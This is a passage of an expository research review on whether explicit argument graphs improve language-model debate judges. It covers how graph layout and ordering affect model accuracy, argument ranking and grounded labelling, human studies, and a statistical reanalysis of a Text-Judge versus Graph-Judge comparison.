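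*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter G1 lost 15 points of accuracy when the nodes were renumbered, but the test also shuffled the links. Replacing the numbers with meaningless strings of letters and digits reduced accuracy further for both G1 and a model with a built-in graph encoder.

An argument graph could contain similar clues. If an extractor always numbers the affirmative side's arguments first, a judge trained on its graphs could learn that low-numbered arguments tend to win or lose. Naming the arguments randomly would remove this clue, along with any useful information in the names, so a researcher who wants the judge to know who made each argument should add a separate label for the speaker.

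The words used for the links also matter. Fatemi and colleagues replaced the single relation "friends" with a random mixture that included "colleagues" and "neighbours", and 11 of 12 accuracy scores changed by three points or less. A judge might cope equally well with "attacks", "objects to" and "disputes", but "refutes" implies that the attack succeeded.

### The order of the links

In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024), Ge, Liu and colleagues kept the list of links and changed only its order. A breadth-first order lists all the links around a starting node before moving outwards, while a depth-first order follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. These are the accuracies for GPT-3.5, in per cent, averaged over five styles of prompt:

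| Task | Random order | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two nodes are connected | 78.4 | 89.4 | 85.2 |
| Find the shortest path | 30.1 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Find a path that visits every node once | 31.5 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Put the nodes in an order that follows the links | 46.9 | 55.4 | 63.2 |

The last task, finding an order that follows the links, is especially relevant to argument graphs because DF-QuAD calculates strengths in such an order, with every attacker and supporter before its target. GPT-3.5 found such an order from a shuffled list less than half the time.

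Ge and colleagues tested whether the better orders helped only by giving away part of the answer. They listed the links along the shortest path itself, and with worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 78.6%, from 67.5% for breadth-first order. Listing the links along the longest path did no better than random order. Since even the shortest-path order left many errors, they concluded that a good order also improves the model's understanding of the graph. But the longest-path order is systematic too and gave no benefit, which is evidence against that conclusion and suggests that an order helps when it suits the question.

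The order of a graph's links can also carry unintended information. *Graph Linearization Methods for Reasoning on Graphs with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that listing links in the order a program had generated them beat a random order on all but one task in one collection. Argument graphs also have a construction order. The system of Pirozelli and colleagues starts from the main conclusion and works outwards, so leaving its links in the order it found them would give the judge a breadth-first list. If a model picks out the strongest objections first, the order will also reflect its assessment of their strength.

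The order of facts had no measurable effect in a more recent experiment. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models facts from Wikidata, a public database, along with questions about them. Each fact links two named things by a relation, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". The facts needed for the answer came first and in sequence in one condition, and were scattered at random in the other. Scores in the two conditions differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

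Canedo's models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are far stronger than GPT-3.5. The facts were also meaningful, and the questions required less searching than finding a path through a graph of numbers. Any of these differences could explain why order stopped mattering, so the result doesn't show that a weak judge can safely read arguments in any order.

### Notation and length

Herbst and colleagues compared ordinary text with JSON and with the code formats of two graph libraries, NetworkX and PyG. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, was about 88% accurate in every notation except PyG. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with JSON, at 34%. G1 usually did best in the notation of its training data. Models trained on argumentation frameworks written in GraphML, DOT and JSON could likewise do best in those formats.

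Graph-learning libraries commonly use an edge index, one of the three layouts in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026). The index gives the sources of all the links in one list and their targets in another. For the captain's case, the two lists would be [a, b, c] and [r, r, b]. A reader has to match the third entries to see that c points to b, which is easy with three links but tedious with 38.

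Herbst and colleagues measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on a task across notations. It averaged 3.5 points for gpt-oss-120B, 5.4 for gpt-oss-20B, about 5.9 for the two Qwen models and about 10 for the two versions of G1. Most of G1's variation was due to PyG. The largest model was the least sensitive, but size may not be the only cause, because the gpt-oss models reasoned at length before answering. The Qwen models' low accuracy also makes them hard to compare, since a model that fails a task in every notation shows no variation.

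Canedo compared seven formats, including sentences, tables and several notations from database software. Answers were scored by F1, which here measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct answer. Five formats scored between 0.580 and 0.589. JSON-LD, a form of JSON for linked data, scored 0.503, and RDF/XML scored 0.495.

JSON-LD and RDF/XML probably did worse because they identified relations by Wikidata's codes, such as P166 for "award received", while the other five formats used readable names. On questions that needed only one fact, the gap between the best and worst formats was 0.234 across all seven formats and 0.021 across the five with readable names. Canedo didn't test JSON-LD with readable names, so the notation itself may still have contributed. This is a reason to label a relation "attacks" in an argument graph instead of using a code.

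On questions that needed three facts, the gap between formats shrank to 0.036. These questions came from a different collection, in which only 16 of 43 sets of facts contained the answer, and a model can't find a missing answer in any format. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that format stops mattering when reasoning gets harder.

Length alone didn't predict accuracy. The same 50 facts took an average of 644 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) when written as sentences and 2,383 in N-Triples, which writes out a web address for every item. Both formats were among the five better ones.

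The stronger models in Canedo's study were less sensitive to format, with a gap of 0.062 between the best and worst formats, compared with 0.160 for the cheaper models. This matters for AI debate because the judge is often the weaker model, so a layout that makes no difference to a frontier model may still affect the judge.

### From graph problems to arguments

A debate judge has to find the replies to each argument, follow chains of replies to the root and weigh the content of the arguments. Graph problems test finding and following links but not weighing content, because their answers depend only on the graph's structure.

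The results for finding and following links probably apply to argument graphs in direction but not in size. A tree of 39 arguments has 38 links, while the largest graphs in the main GraphOmni tests averaged 78 links for 27 nodes. Trees are also easier for some tasks. On the largest graphs, models correctly listed the nodes outwards from a starting point 27.6% of the time when the graph was tree-like, and between 4.0% and 13.8% of the time for other types. Layout may therefore matter less for a typical argument graph than for a dense graph of numbered nodes.

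Argument graphs are also harder because their links have a direction and are either attacks or supports, whereas most of the test graphs had plain links that ran both ways. To assess the captain's case, the judge has to follow the path from c to b to r and also notice that both links are attacks, so that c favours the claim. None of these experiments tested whether a model can combine links that cancel each other out.

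The experiments closest to weighing content used citation networks, in which each node is a paper. Ge and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to predict a paper's category from the categories of the papers around it. In one collection, the best order raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.3%, a much smaller gain than for shortest paths. But the prompt gave only a category number for each paper, which is far less information than the text of an argument. *GraphSOS* (2025) uses richer descriptions in an example where a model trained on graphs classified a paper correctly with one ordering of the network and incorrectly with another. This single example doesn't show how often order changes the answer.

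A judge could depend less on the layout when the statements in the graph are meaningful text. Someone who reads that the captain was ashore all morning and that the log has the captain on board at dawn can see the conflict without a link between the two statements. A model may be able to do the same even if it misreads the notation, but then it may not need the graph either. If a judge gives the same verdicts in every layout, the layouts may be equally clear, or the judge may be ignoring the links.

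Changing a link can help tell these apart. If the graph marks the log as support for the alibi, DF-QuAD lowers the root's score from 0.68 to 0.33. A judge that follows the links should then reject the claim, while a judge that relies on the text should still accept it. Ignoring a false link may be good judgment, so the test works better when the wording is ambiguous. A researcher could also replace each argument with a placeholder and its score, so that the judge has only the graph to use.

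The order in which a graph problem is written affects how easily a model can find information. An argument's position in a debate can also make it more persuasive, so shuffling an argument graph changes both how easy its arguments are to find and how persuasive they are.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The two judges should read the same argument text with the same numbering, but only one should see the links between arguments. A third judge can read the original transcript to measure what is lost in extracting the arguments.

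Han and colleagues gave Graph-Judge links and scores together, so the two still need to be tested separately. Testing one version with only links and another with only scores would show which addition matters. Han and colleagues also removed winner announcements and voting results from every debate before using it. This precaution is important when comparing formats, because an extractor might drop a line that reveals the winner, leaving it only in the transcript.

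Adding links makes the input longer, so a judge that doesn't see the links should receive neutral text of similar length. Canedo's results suggest that extra text does little harm in itself, since increasing the number of facts from 50 to 200 changed the score by only 0.007. Irrelevant arguments might still sway a debate judge, so a word count for each argument would be safer padding than additional claims.

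Researchers should randomize the order of arguments and links, using several versions of each graph. They can't shuffle a transcript the same way, because replies could come before the points they answer. To compare graphs with transcripts, they can keep the arguments in speaking order in both formats and shuffle only the graph's links. Swapping which side speaks first in both formats would control for the advantage of having the last word.

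Testing several layouts guards against a lucky choice. Suppose a judge is right 72% of the time with transcripts, and 69%, 73%, 74% and 80% of the time with four layouts of the same graphs. The best layout gives a gain of 8 points, but the average gain is 2. The 80% would be convincing if the researcher had already chosen that layout using other debates. The transcript format should be tuned just as carefully, by trying different headings and speaker labels. Tuning only one side is tempting because it takes little effort. In GraphOmni, an automated search tried about a quarter of the possible combinations of format, prompt and model, and its best find reached, on average, about 90% of the highest accuracy.

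Both judges must also get the same instructions. Canedo first found that giving models facts from the database lowered their scores by 0.082 on questions needing three facts. However, those models were told to use only the facts provided, while the models without them could answer from memory. When both had the same instructions, the facts raised scores by 0.268. It would be a similar mistake to tell one judge to follow the graph strictly while letting the other use its general knowledge.

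The form of the answer can also distort the scores. Canedo tried to measure how much the strict instruction reduced accuracy when the right facts were present. Accuracy fell by 0.045 when the scoring program accepted free-form answers, but rose by 0.039 when it accepted only answers in the required form. Debate judges should therefore report their verdict and confidence in the same form, whichever format they read.

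Both formats should also be tested on the same debates. In another of Canedo's tests, prompts with 25 facts scored 0.737 and prompts with only the necessary facts scored 0.752 on the questions that both conditions included. But the 25-fact condition had left out many of the harder questions. With those included, the necessary-facts score was 0.591, which made the 25-fact prompts seem far better. The same problem could easily arise with argument graphs, since extraction is most likely to fail on long or confused debates. If a researcher drops those debates from the graph condition but keeps them for the transcript, the graph will look better than it is.

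## Whether models can work out which arguments survive

A clear layout makes a graph easier to read, but the judge still has to work out which arguments stand after the replies. A judge reading a transcript must infer from the prose how the arguments are linked, while a judge reading a graph is given the links and must follow them to a conclusion. A graph is therefore most useful to models that have trouble inferring the links but can follow them once they are given.

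### Ranking arguments from prose

Sanayei and colleagues provide the main evidence on whether models can infer argument structure. They used argument graphs as an answer key and never showed them to the models. Their data were 19 debates from DebatePedia, an online encyclopedia of pro and con arguments, and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*. The DebatePedia debates average 13 arguments, and the acts have 39, 33 and 11. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) ranked the arguments in each debate.

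The main score is Spearman's rank correlation between the model's ranking and the one QuAD produces from the hidden graph:

ρ = Σ (xᵢ − m)(yᵢ − m) / √(Σ (xᵢ − m)² × Σ (yᵢ − m)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the places of argument i in the two rankings, and m is the average place. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0 and reversed ones score −1. In the captain's case, where the key ranks b last, a model that wrongly accepted the alibi and ranked the arguments r, b, a, c would score 0.32.

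The plain prompt asked for a ranking by logical strength and by the attacks and supports between arguments. Other prompts added examples, or told the model to reason about each argument and write out the links before ranking. These are the averages for the four models:

| Prompt | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three examples with only the correct ranking | 0.29 | 0.24 |
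| Reasoning and links first, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning and links first, three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Even the best result matches the key only moderately. Sanayei and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of arguments. The best average τ on DebatePedia was 0.42, which means that the models put roughly 71% of pairs in the same order as the key. Guessing would give 50%, and the plain prompt gave about 55%.

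Larger models did better. Llama 3.1 405B beat the 70B model, while an 8B version did poorly on long debates and often failed to follow the answer format. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, matched the strongest of the four models on the play but scored below all of them on DebatePedia and often made format errors. Current models are much stronger than any of these, but debate judges are often small models.

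### An answer key that ignores evidence

A low score doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the debate. The uniform base score of 0.5 keeps anyone's opinion out of the key, so strength depends on the links alone. One of Sanayei and colleagues' examples, a debate on random breath tests for drivers, shows the consequences:

| Argument, shortened | Link | Strength in the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random tests deter drunk driving. | main claim | 0.49 |
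| 2. A European review stresses drivers' fear of detection. | supports 1 | 0.50 |
| 3. Many countries with random tests saw no real fall. | attacks 1 | 0.75 |
| 4. A Maryland survey found no deterrent effect. | supports 3 | 0.50 |
| 5. Alcohol-related crashes fell 20% in states with checkpoints. | supports 1 | 0.25 |
| 6. Repeat drunk drivers ignore such deterrents. | attacks 5 | 0.50 |
| 7. Random tests work better than the alternatives. | supports 1 | 0.25 |
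| 8. Police catch most drunk drivers in other ways. | attacks 7 | 0.50 |

Argument 5 cites a specific fall in crashes, but it ranks joint last because one argument attacks it. A model that ranked it higher because of this figure would lose marks, even though its instructions were to consider logical strength. The four unanswered arguments tie at 0.50, and the main claim scores less than 0.01 below them, so the key ranks it lower because of a negligible difference. DF-QuAD would produce the same order, so the problem comes from the equal base scores, not the choice of QuAD.

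### Length and order

The models did worse on long debates. With three worked examples, they averaged 0.43 on the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 on the one with 33 and 0.33 on the one with 39. Three acts are a small sample, but the models scored a similar 0.46 on the DebatePedia debates, which are about as short as the shortest act. The models may have been trained on the play or the debates. Sanayei and colleagues suspect that examples in the prompt can trigger recall of memorized text, which would make some scores too high.

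To test whether the order of the speeches mattered, they put each debate into five random orders that respected its links and gave the shuffled versions to Llama 3 70B. With three worked examples in the prompt, its score fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. They conclude that models depend more on the flow of the conversation than on the structure of the argument. With the plain prompt, however, shuffling raised the score on the play from 0.09 to 0.11.

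Shuffling also removes information, because a line in a play often answers the line before it. A human reader would lose that clue too. But a judge that relies on the order of lines will have trouble when a reply comes several speeches after its target, and an explicit link between the two would solve that problem.

Sanayei and colleagues also divided the arguments in each DebatePedia debate into quarters by length. With the plain prompt, the correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter, 0.11 for the third and 0.24 for the longest. With three worked examples, it was between 0.63 and 0.69 for all four. When they divided the arguments by position instead, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.31 with the plain prompt. Worked examples raised it to between 0.41 and 0.72, and it was lowest for the earliest arguments.

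The paper calls these differences length and position biases, but the scores only measure how well models rank arguments of similar length or position against each other. They don't show that models favour long or late arguments, which is the bias a debater could exploit. The correlations are also unstable, because a quarter of a 13-argument debate is only three or four arguments.

### Good links, mediocre rankings

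The prompts that asked for links also allowed Sanayei and colleagues to test how well models recovered the hidden graph. A link counted as correct only if both arguments and the label were right. These are the average F1 scores:

| Worked examples in the prompt | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| One | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Three | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The best of these scores is far above the 0.23 that Pirozelli and colleagues' system scored on student essays when it was given the arguments in advance. The structure of the debates may explain part of the gap. In the breath-test debate, four of the seven links lead to the opening claim, so a model could find more than half of the links by connecting everything to that claim.

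Prompts with worked examples improved both the links and the rankings, which Sanayei and colleagues take as a sign that finding the structure helps a model to rank. GPT-4o's results on the shortest act of the play don't fit this pattern. As the number of worked examples went from zero to one to three, its F1 for links rose from 0.62 to 0.70 to 0.90, but its rank correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.47 to 0.41. The act has only 11 arguments, so the fall may be chance. Still, a model that had nearly the whole graph and could calculate strengths from it should have come much closer to the key. GPT-4o either couldn't do the calculation or kept weighing the content, as the prompt encouraged.

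The study did not give the same models the annotators' graph, so its results are a reason to try a graph format but not evidence that it helps. Some models ranked the arguments after drawing their own graph, but the same prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which could account for the improvement.

### Grounded labelling

Once a graph is explicit, a judge needs a way to get from the links to a conclusion. One of the simplest is grounded labelling, which uses only attacks and has no scores. It works as follows:

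1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and label the remaining arguments undecided.

In the captain's case, nothing attacks the gangway log (c), so the procedure accepts it. The procedure then rejects the alibi (b) because the log attacks it, and accepts the main claim (r) because the alibi was its only attacker. Without the log, the procedure would accept the alibi and reject the claim. The engineer's report (a) has no effect either way, because it only supports the claim.

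Han and colleagues define the set of accepted arguments by building it in rounds, starting from an empty set. Each round adds every argument that the set defends, meaning that its members between them attack all of that argument's attackers. The first round adds a and c, which have no attackers and so need no defence. The second adds r, because c attacks b, and the third adds nothing.

Grounded labelling reaches the same verdicts here as DF-QuAD, but it does not account for how strong an attack is. Suppose the log were barely legible, with a base score of 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, the alibi would keep a strength of 0.72, the root would drop to 0.44 and the claim would fail. Grounded labelling would still accept the claim, because even a weak attack removes its target if nothing attacks it in turn.

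Arguments remain undecided only when the graph contains a circle. If the purser's diary recorded that the captain was ashore until noon, the diary and the log would attack each other. The procedure could accept neither, so the diary, the log, the alibi and the main claim would all stay undecided. A tree has no circles, so the procedure accepts or rejects every argument in it.

### Training models to label graphs

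Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, tested whether language models can carry out this procedure. They generated random graphs of 6 to 25 arguments, 60,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The arguments were numbers with no text, and each graph was written in GraphML, JSON or DOT, a language for describing graphs. The training answers showed each labelling step before the result.

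A model got credit for a graph only if it found exactly the right set of accepted arguments. The untrained models had a prompt that explained the procedure:

| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48% | – |
| GPT-4o | 54% | – |

Many of the mistakes were bookkeeping errors. Models listed attacks that didn't exist, misstated labels they had already assigned, stopped too early, or labelled an argument before settling the status of its attackers. An untrained judge could make the same mistakes even with a perfect argument graph.

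Li and colleagues also tested the trained models on graphs of 26 to 35 arguments, larger than any in training. Qwen averaged 85% and Llama 80%, and accuracy declined as the graphs grew. Versions trained only on final answers averaged 68% and 58%, and their accuracy fell to about 30% at some sizes. Training on the result of each step, without the reason for it, raised these averages only to 72% and 66%, so the models benefited mainly from learning why each label followed.

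Random graphs with cycles are harder to label than debate trees, so a model might do better on a tree of the same size. But a simple program can label any of these graphs without error, and Li and colleagues used one to produce the correct answers. Training a judge to do the same is useful only if the judge also contributes something the program can't, such as noticing that an attack in the graph makes no sense. An experiment with numbered arguments can't test whether it does. *GRASP* (2026) has models assess individual links and uses a fixed formula for the rest.

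### Tests on 2026 models

Newer models still make mistakes on a harder version of the task. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of premises, rules and preferences written in symbols, and asked whether certain claims were justified, overruled or undecided under the grounded rule. The models were not given a graph, so they had to build the arguments, find the conflicts and decide which attacks succeeded before they could label anything.

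The table gives each model's best result on 120 such problems. A problem counts as solved only if every status is correct, and the partial score, out of 100, gives credit for incomplete answers.

| Model | Solved | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.3% | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 44.2% | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.2% | 89.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.0% | 77.4 |
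| GPT-OSS 120B | 15.8% | 78.1 |

A debate judge needs the status of only one claim, so the share of problems solved understates how well the models would judge debates. The partial scores may overstate it, because errors were more common on claims that depended on long chains of reasoning, and all the chains in a debate end at the root claim.

Accuracy also fell as the problems became more complex. Qwen3.5 27B solved 72.5% of the simplest third and 10.0% of the most complex third, while its partial score dropped only from 95.1 to 84.5. Qwen3.8 27B solved 44.2% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting but 5.8% at its lowest, so a judge that answers quickly to save money could be much less reliable. Deveci and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones.

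They also trained Qwen3.5 4B on freshly generated problems. On the six tasks that involve analysing a set of premises and rules, its success rate rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. Li and colleagues' much larger gains suggest that labelling a finished graph is easy to learn and that working out which arguments attack which is harder. The two studies used different training methods, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, a judge would benefit from having someone else supply the links between arguments.

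Debates are harder still because the arguments arrive one at a time. In the captain's case, a judge who reads line by line should reject the claim at line 3 and accept it again at line 4. *DERELAB* (2026) tests this kind of revision with conversations in which new evidence defeats an earlier conclusion, and reports that accuracy falls as the reasoning becomes more complex. Deveci and colleagues found that on a similar test, Belief-R, Qwen3.5 4B almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it, before or after training.

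### Whether a graph helps people

Experiments with people have included the comparison that Sanayei and colleagues left out. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, had 98 students in Belgrade rate the strength of arguments in 16 short cases. All of them first went through a tutorial on arguments and attacks. After that, 41 students saw only the text of each case, and 57 saw the text with a drawing of the graph. The table shows how often their ratings followed five formal principles, in per cent:

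| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Adding unrelated arguments doesn't change a ranking. | 73.1 | 88.8 |
| Arguments in equivalent positions in a graph get equal ratings. | 71.5 | 91.4 |
| Two cases with the same graph get matching ratings. | 24.9 | 63.5 |
| An unattacked argument rates above every attacked one. | 47.3 | 73.0 |
| An unattacked argument gets the top rating. | 38.8 | 57.2 |

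The students who saw the graph did better on all 44 items, and the difference was statistically significant on 27. But a rating can follow the principles without being right. In one case about the length of tennis matches, no argument attacked a remark that young players should get more money, so the last principle required students to rate the remark "very strong" whether or not they agreed.

The drawings also contained judgments on questions the text left open. In another case, two historians and a man called Roger disagreed about how many wives a painter had. The graph showed the historians attacking Roger but not Roger attacking them, partly because Vesic and colleagues considered a historian more trustworthy, so students who saw the arrows learned whom the researchers believed. A judge given an extracted argument graph is in the same position, and may agree with the graph more often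 without reasoning any better.

These results also weaken Sanayei and colleagues' case for their answer key. They chose QuAD partly because of this experiment, but ratings fitted the principles much better among students who saw a graph. Their models read only text, and students who did the same rated unattacked arguments above attacked ones less than half the time. People given only text might therefore also score poorly against the key.

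A larger study didn't find this benefit of a graph when it tested the pattern that decides the captain's case, in which one argument defeats the attacker of another. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, showed three arguments to 1,048 people in Britain and the United States. In one version, the claim was that it wouldn't rain, the objection was that there were clouds, and the reply was that clouds of that type don't produce rain. Under the formal principle, people should rate the claim above the objection, and the reply at least as high as the claim. Only 10.3% to 16.5% of each group did so, and seeing the graph made no significant difference.

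Participants could have understood the exchange and still sensibly rated the claim about rain low after the objection failed, because the claim came without any reason. They also spent an average of only 100 seconds on the study, and Petrović and colleagues suggest that people may need instruction before a graph helps them.

A later experiment supports that suggestion. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026) partly replicated the original benefit of graphs but found that it didn't extend to the principle in the rain example. A short tutorial improved compliance with several principles. Drawing a graph also helped people who weren't shown one.

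These participants looked at drawings, whereas a model judge usually reads a graph as text. Li and colleagues gave a trained vision model an image of the graph, but it labelled 98% of graphs correctly with or without the image, which left almost no room for the image to improve accuracy. The findings on instruction may apply more directly to models. A judge that receives an argument graph may need an explanation of how a defeated objection affects the claim it attacked. If so, the judge that reads the transcript should get the same explanation.

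## Direct comparisons of judges with and without the graph

For language models, the closest equivalent to these experiments with people is the comparison of Text-Judge and Graph-Judge by Han and colleagues. Accuracy with and without the graph differed by little more than a point, a gap that could easily be chance.

### The debates and the graphs

Every case asks a yes-or-no question about how a debate between people ended:

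| Collection | Cases | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Change My View (Reddit) | 498 | Did this chain of replies change the original poster's view? |
| DebateArt (online debates) | 94 | Did the side in favour win? |
| CEDAR (debates in Chinese) | 489 | Did the affirmative side win? |
| IQ2 (live Oxford-style debates) | 105 | Did the side in favour gain more audience support? |
| US Supreme Court | 500 | Did the petitioner win? |
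| Wikipedia deletion discussions | 500 | Did the editors choose this outcome? |

Han and colleagues report the total of 2,186 and the 500 Wikipedia cases, and the other counts follow from their percentages. The Wikipedia cases come from 250 discussions, each used twice, once with the outcome the editors chose and once with a wrong one.

One language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, builds the graphs by taking the part of each speaker in turn. It reads the whole debate and then that speaker's contributions in order, and writes one argument from the speaker's point of view. It marks the argument as supporting or attacking the root claim, which is a statement such as "the petitioner wins". These arguments make up the shallow graph. For the deeper graph, the model takes each part again and writes two more arguments, one that supports an argument in the first layer and one that attacks an argument there.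 A debate with N speakers therefore yields N arguments in the shallow graph and 3N in the deeper one.

The captain's case has two speakers, so its shallow graph would have only two arguments, perhaps the engineer's report and the alibi. The deeper graph would add four more, one of which could be the gangway log, as an attack on the alibi. But the model would also write an attack and a support for the opponent, who spoke only once, because the procedure fixes the number of second-layer attacks and supports regardless of how much the speakers rebutted each other. The model may even attack an argument that it wrote for the same speaker.

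DeepSeek then scores each argument and each link for validity. A different system, Perplexity Decider, provides the starting score for the root claim. It reads the original debate and returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

### What the judges read and how they did

DeepSeek also acts as the judge. In the direct reading, it gets the debate itself and no generated arguments. Text-Judge gets the generated arguments. Graph-Judge gets the same arguments plus the links, DeepSeek's scores and Decider's starting score. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for these three setups and for two methods without a judge. One counts how many speakers' arguments favour the claim, and the other applies DF-QuAD to the graph.

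| Method | Shallow graph | Deeper graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading (no graph) | 74.38 | 74.38 |
| Text-Judge | 75.07 | 73.92 |
| Graph-Judge | 74.84 | 75.07 |
| Count of speakers | 71.82 | 71.82 |
| DF-QuAD | 78.32 | 78.41 |

Graph-Judge got 5 fewer cases right than Text-Judge with the shallow graphs and 25 more with the deeper ones. Its average lead across the two depths is less than half a point.

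Depth might matter because the links add more information in a deeper graph. In a shallow graph, every argument bears directly on the root claim, so the links record only which side each argument is on, which a reader can usually tell from the text. In a deeper graph, an argument may rebut another argument, and a judge without links has to work out which one. The results fit this explanation, but most of the change came from Text-Judge, which lost 25 cases when the extra arguments were added, while Graph-Judge gained 5. If the effect is real, the links helped mainly by keeping the extra arguments from confusing the judge.

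Han and colleagues don't specify whether Text-Judge and Graph-Judge also saw the debate. If they didn't, comparing the direct reading with Graph-Judge compares a transcript with a graph, and the graph is ahead by 10 cases at one depth and 15 at the other. If they did, the arguments, links and scores added almost nothing to what DeepSeek could already get from the transcript. Either way, comparing Text-Judge with Graph-Judge is cleaner, since both read the same generated arguments.

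### Whether 25 cases could be chance

Both judges decided the same cases, so the uncertainty depends on how often their verdicts differed. On a yes-or-no question, whenever two judges disagree, exactly one of them is right. The standard error of the gap between them is:

Standard error = √((p − d²) / n)

Here p is the share of cases on which the judges disagreed, d is the gap in accuracy and n is the number of cases. Han and colleagues don't report p. If it was 10%, then with d = 0.0115 and n = 2,186 the standard error of d is about 0.68 percentage points. Graph-Judge would then have been right on about 122 of the disputed cases and Text-Judge on about 97. If the two judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of the time.

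The number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a gap of 1.15 points and 10% disagreement, this gives about 5,900 cases, 2.7 times as many as in the experiment. Other rates of disagreement change the answer considerably:

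| Cases judged differently | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the graph's gain (points) | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 to 2.1 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 0.7 | −0.2 to 2.5 | 5,900 |
| 20% | 1.0 | −0.7 to 3.0 | 11,900 |

The gap is statistically significant only if the judges disagreed on fewer than about 7.5% of cases. That is possible, since both judges were the same model reading the same arguments, and the Wikipedia cases were so easy that they probably produced few disagreements. But the calculation treats every case as independent, while the Wikipedia cases come in pairs from the same discussion. A judge that misreads one discussion can get both cases wrong, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The 25-case lead is also the better of two results, and the other favoured Text-Judge.

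The experiment is more informative about large effects. A gain of 5 points would lie well outside the interval at any of these rates of disagreement. So giving this judge links and scores of this kind probably doesn't greatly improve its accuracy on these debates, though a gain or loss of about a point remains possible.

Publishing the number of changed verdicts would settle much of this. When Elasky and colleagues test what the later speeches in a debate contribute, they report for each comparison how many verdicts switched from accepting the solution to rejecting it, how many switched the other way, and how the error rate changed. The same figures for Text-Judge and Graph-Judge would replace the assumed 10% with a measured value.

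### Worse than one of its own inputs

DeepSeek itself produced most of what Graph-Judge received, including the arguments, the links and their scores. The main outside information was Decider's starting score. That score alone, with a cut-off of 0.5, gave the right verdict in 76.99% of cases. Graph-Judge had the score in its prompt but was right in only 75.07% of cases on the deeper graphs, 42 fewer cases than if it had copied the score's verdict. This difference is harder to attribute to chance, because it stays significant unless Graph-Judge and Decider disagreed on more than about a fifth of the cases.

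A judge can't be expected to identify a number in its prompt as more reliable than its own reading. Still, the result suggests that a judge given more information won't necessarily use the most reliable part of it.

The starting score also makes it impossible to attribute the 1.15-point gain to the links. Text-Judge scored 73.92% and Decider 76.99%, so even if the links had no effect, Graph-Judge could have reached 75.07% by adopting Decider's answer in a random 37% of the cases where Text-Judge and Decider disagreed. It's also possible that the links helped and the scores did harm.

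Simpler ways of using the transcript did at least as well. DeepSeek scored 75.62% when it reasoned step by step about the debate before answering, and 76.44% when it answered five times and took the majority verdict. The graph also takes a lot of computation. For a debate with four speakers, writing the arguments for the deeper version takes 12 model calls before any scoring. A fair test of the format would give the transcript judge the same amount of computation.

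### Why the formula scored higher

DF-QuAD turned the same deeper graphs into verdicts that were 78.41% accurate, 73 cases better than Graph-Judge. It might seem that a formula can use a graph and a model can't. Han and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what mattered, and their results point to a narrower explanation:

| Starting score of the root | Scores for arguments and links | Accuracy (%) |
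|---|---|---|
| From Decider | Separate | 78.41 |
| From Decider | One combined score | 76.72 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Separate | 74.75 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | One combined score | 72.37 |

When the root's starting score is fixed at 0.5, DF-QuAD relies only on the graph, and its accuracy falls to 74.75%, about the same as Graph-Judge and the direct reading. DF-QuAD's advantage over Graph-Judge therefore depends on the starting score, which DF-QuAD must use but Graph-Judge could ignore.

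The arguments improved on the starting score by only 31 cases, and only when DeepSeek scored arguments and links separately. With combined scores, the method did slightly worse than Decider alone. Accuracy dropped from 78.41% to 75.30% when the starting score came from DeepSeek instead of Decider, and was 76.53% when Decider supplied all the scores.

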